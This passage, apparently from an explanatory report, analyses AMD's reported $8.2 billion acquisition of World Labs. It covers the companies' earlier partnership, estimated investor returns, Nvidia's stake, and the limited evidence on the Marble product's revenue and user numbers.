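The two companies had worked together since 2025 on training and running World Labs' models on AMD chips. This makes the explanation more believable, because both sides had seen what they could do together before they agreed to merge. It doesn't explain why World Labs would sell by September after raising $1 billion in February. Nobody involved has said that World Labs was short of money, but it may have expected its next models to cost far more than Atlas, or $8.2 billion may simply have been a very good offer.

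#### What investors gained

Investors in the February round would have gained about 64% in seven months if the reported $5 billion valuation included the $1 billion raised, or about 37% if it didn't. Autodesk's $200 million would have become roughly $330 million or $270 million. These estimates don't account for any new shares that World Labs issued between the round and the sale, for example to pay for SceniX.

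Deutscher expected Nvidia to make a significant return as well. Because AMD paid in shares, Nvidia would normally have received stock in its closest challenger in AI chips, but the companies haven't said how they handled Nvidia's stake.

AMD could afford to take a chance on World Labs. Its share price had nearly tripled during 2026, bringing its value to about $1 trillion, and World Labs cost around 0.8% of that. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that AMD's shares barely moved after the announcement. A purchase this small would probably have had little effect on them whether or not investors liked the deal.

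### Revenue and users

World Labs doesn't appear to have published Marble's revenue, user count or number of paying users. AMD didn't mention any of these figures when it gave its reasons for the purchase. The announcement Gibson reports describes World Labs as "an AI model and research lab" and doesn't mention Marble by name.

There are a few indirect signs of use:

- World Labs' case studies and the companies it names as World API customers prove that Marble has real users, but not how many.
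- World Labs published median prices for API requests to Marble 1.1 Plus up to June 2026, so customers had made enough requests for it to calculate them. It could have done that with a few dozen requests or with a million.
- It later halved the rate at which API customers can start new worlds. Heavy demand could explain this, but so could a wish to prevent abuse or to free up chips for Atlas.
- The beginners in Pyae's study were fairly positive about continuing to use Marble, but saying so in a questionnaire is much easier than paying $20 a month.

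The $8.2 billion price is only weak evidence that people want Marble. AMD must have seen World Labs' accounts before it bought the company, but investors and acquirers pay for what they expect a company to do in future, and AMD's expectations were about researchers, models and chip design. A buyer who wants a research team may pay the same whether the team's first product has a thousand subscribers or a hundred thousand.

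The price is about $117 million per employee. That overstates what AMD paid for the people, because it also got the models, the software and whatever remained of the money raised in February. If $700 million of that money was still in the bank, the net price was $7.5 billion, or $107 million per employee.

Marble's subscriptions probably explain little of World Labs' $8.2 billion valuation. For a rough estimate, suppose a buyer paid ten times a software company's yearly revenue, which would be generous for many businesses. World Labs would then need revenue of $820 million a year to be worth $8.2 billion, or about 1.95 million people paying $420 each for a full year of the Pro plan. AMD's reasons for buying the company would still have made sense with a thousandth as many subscribers.
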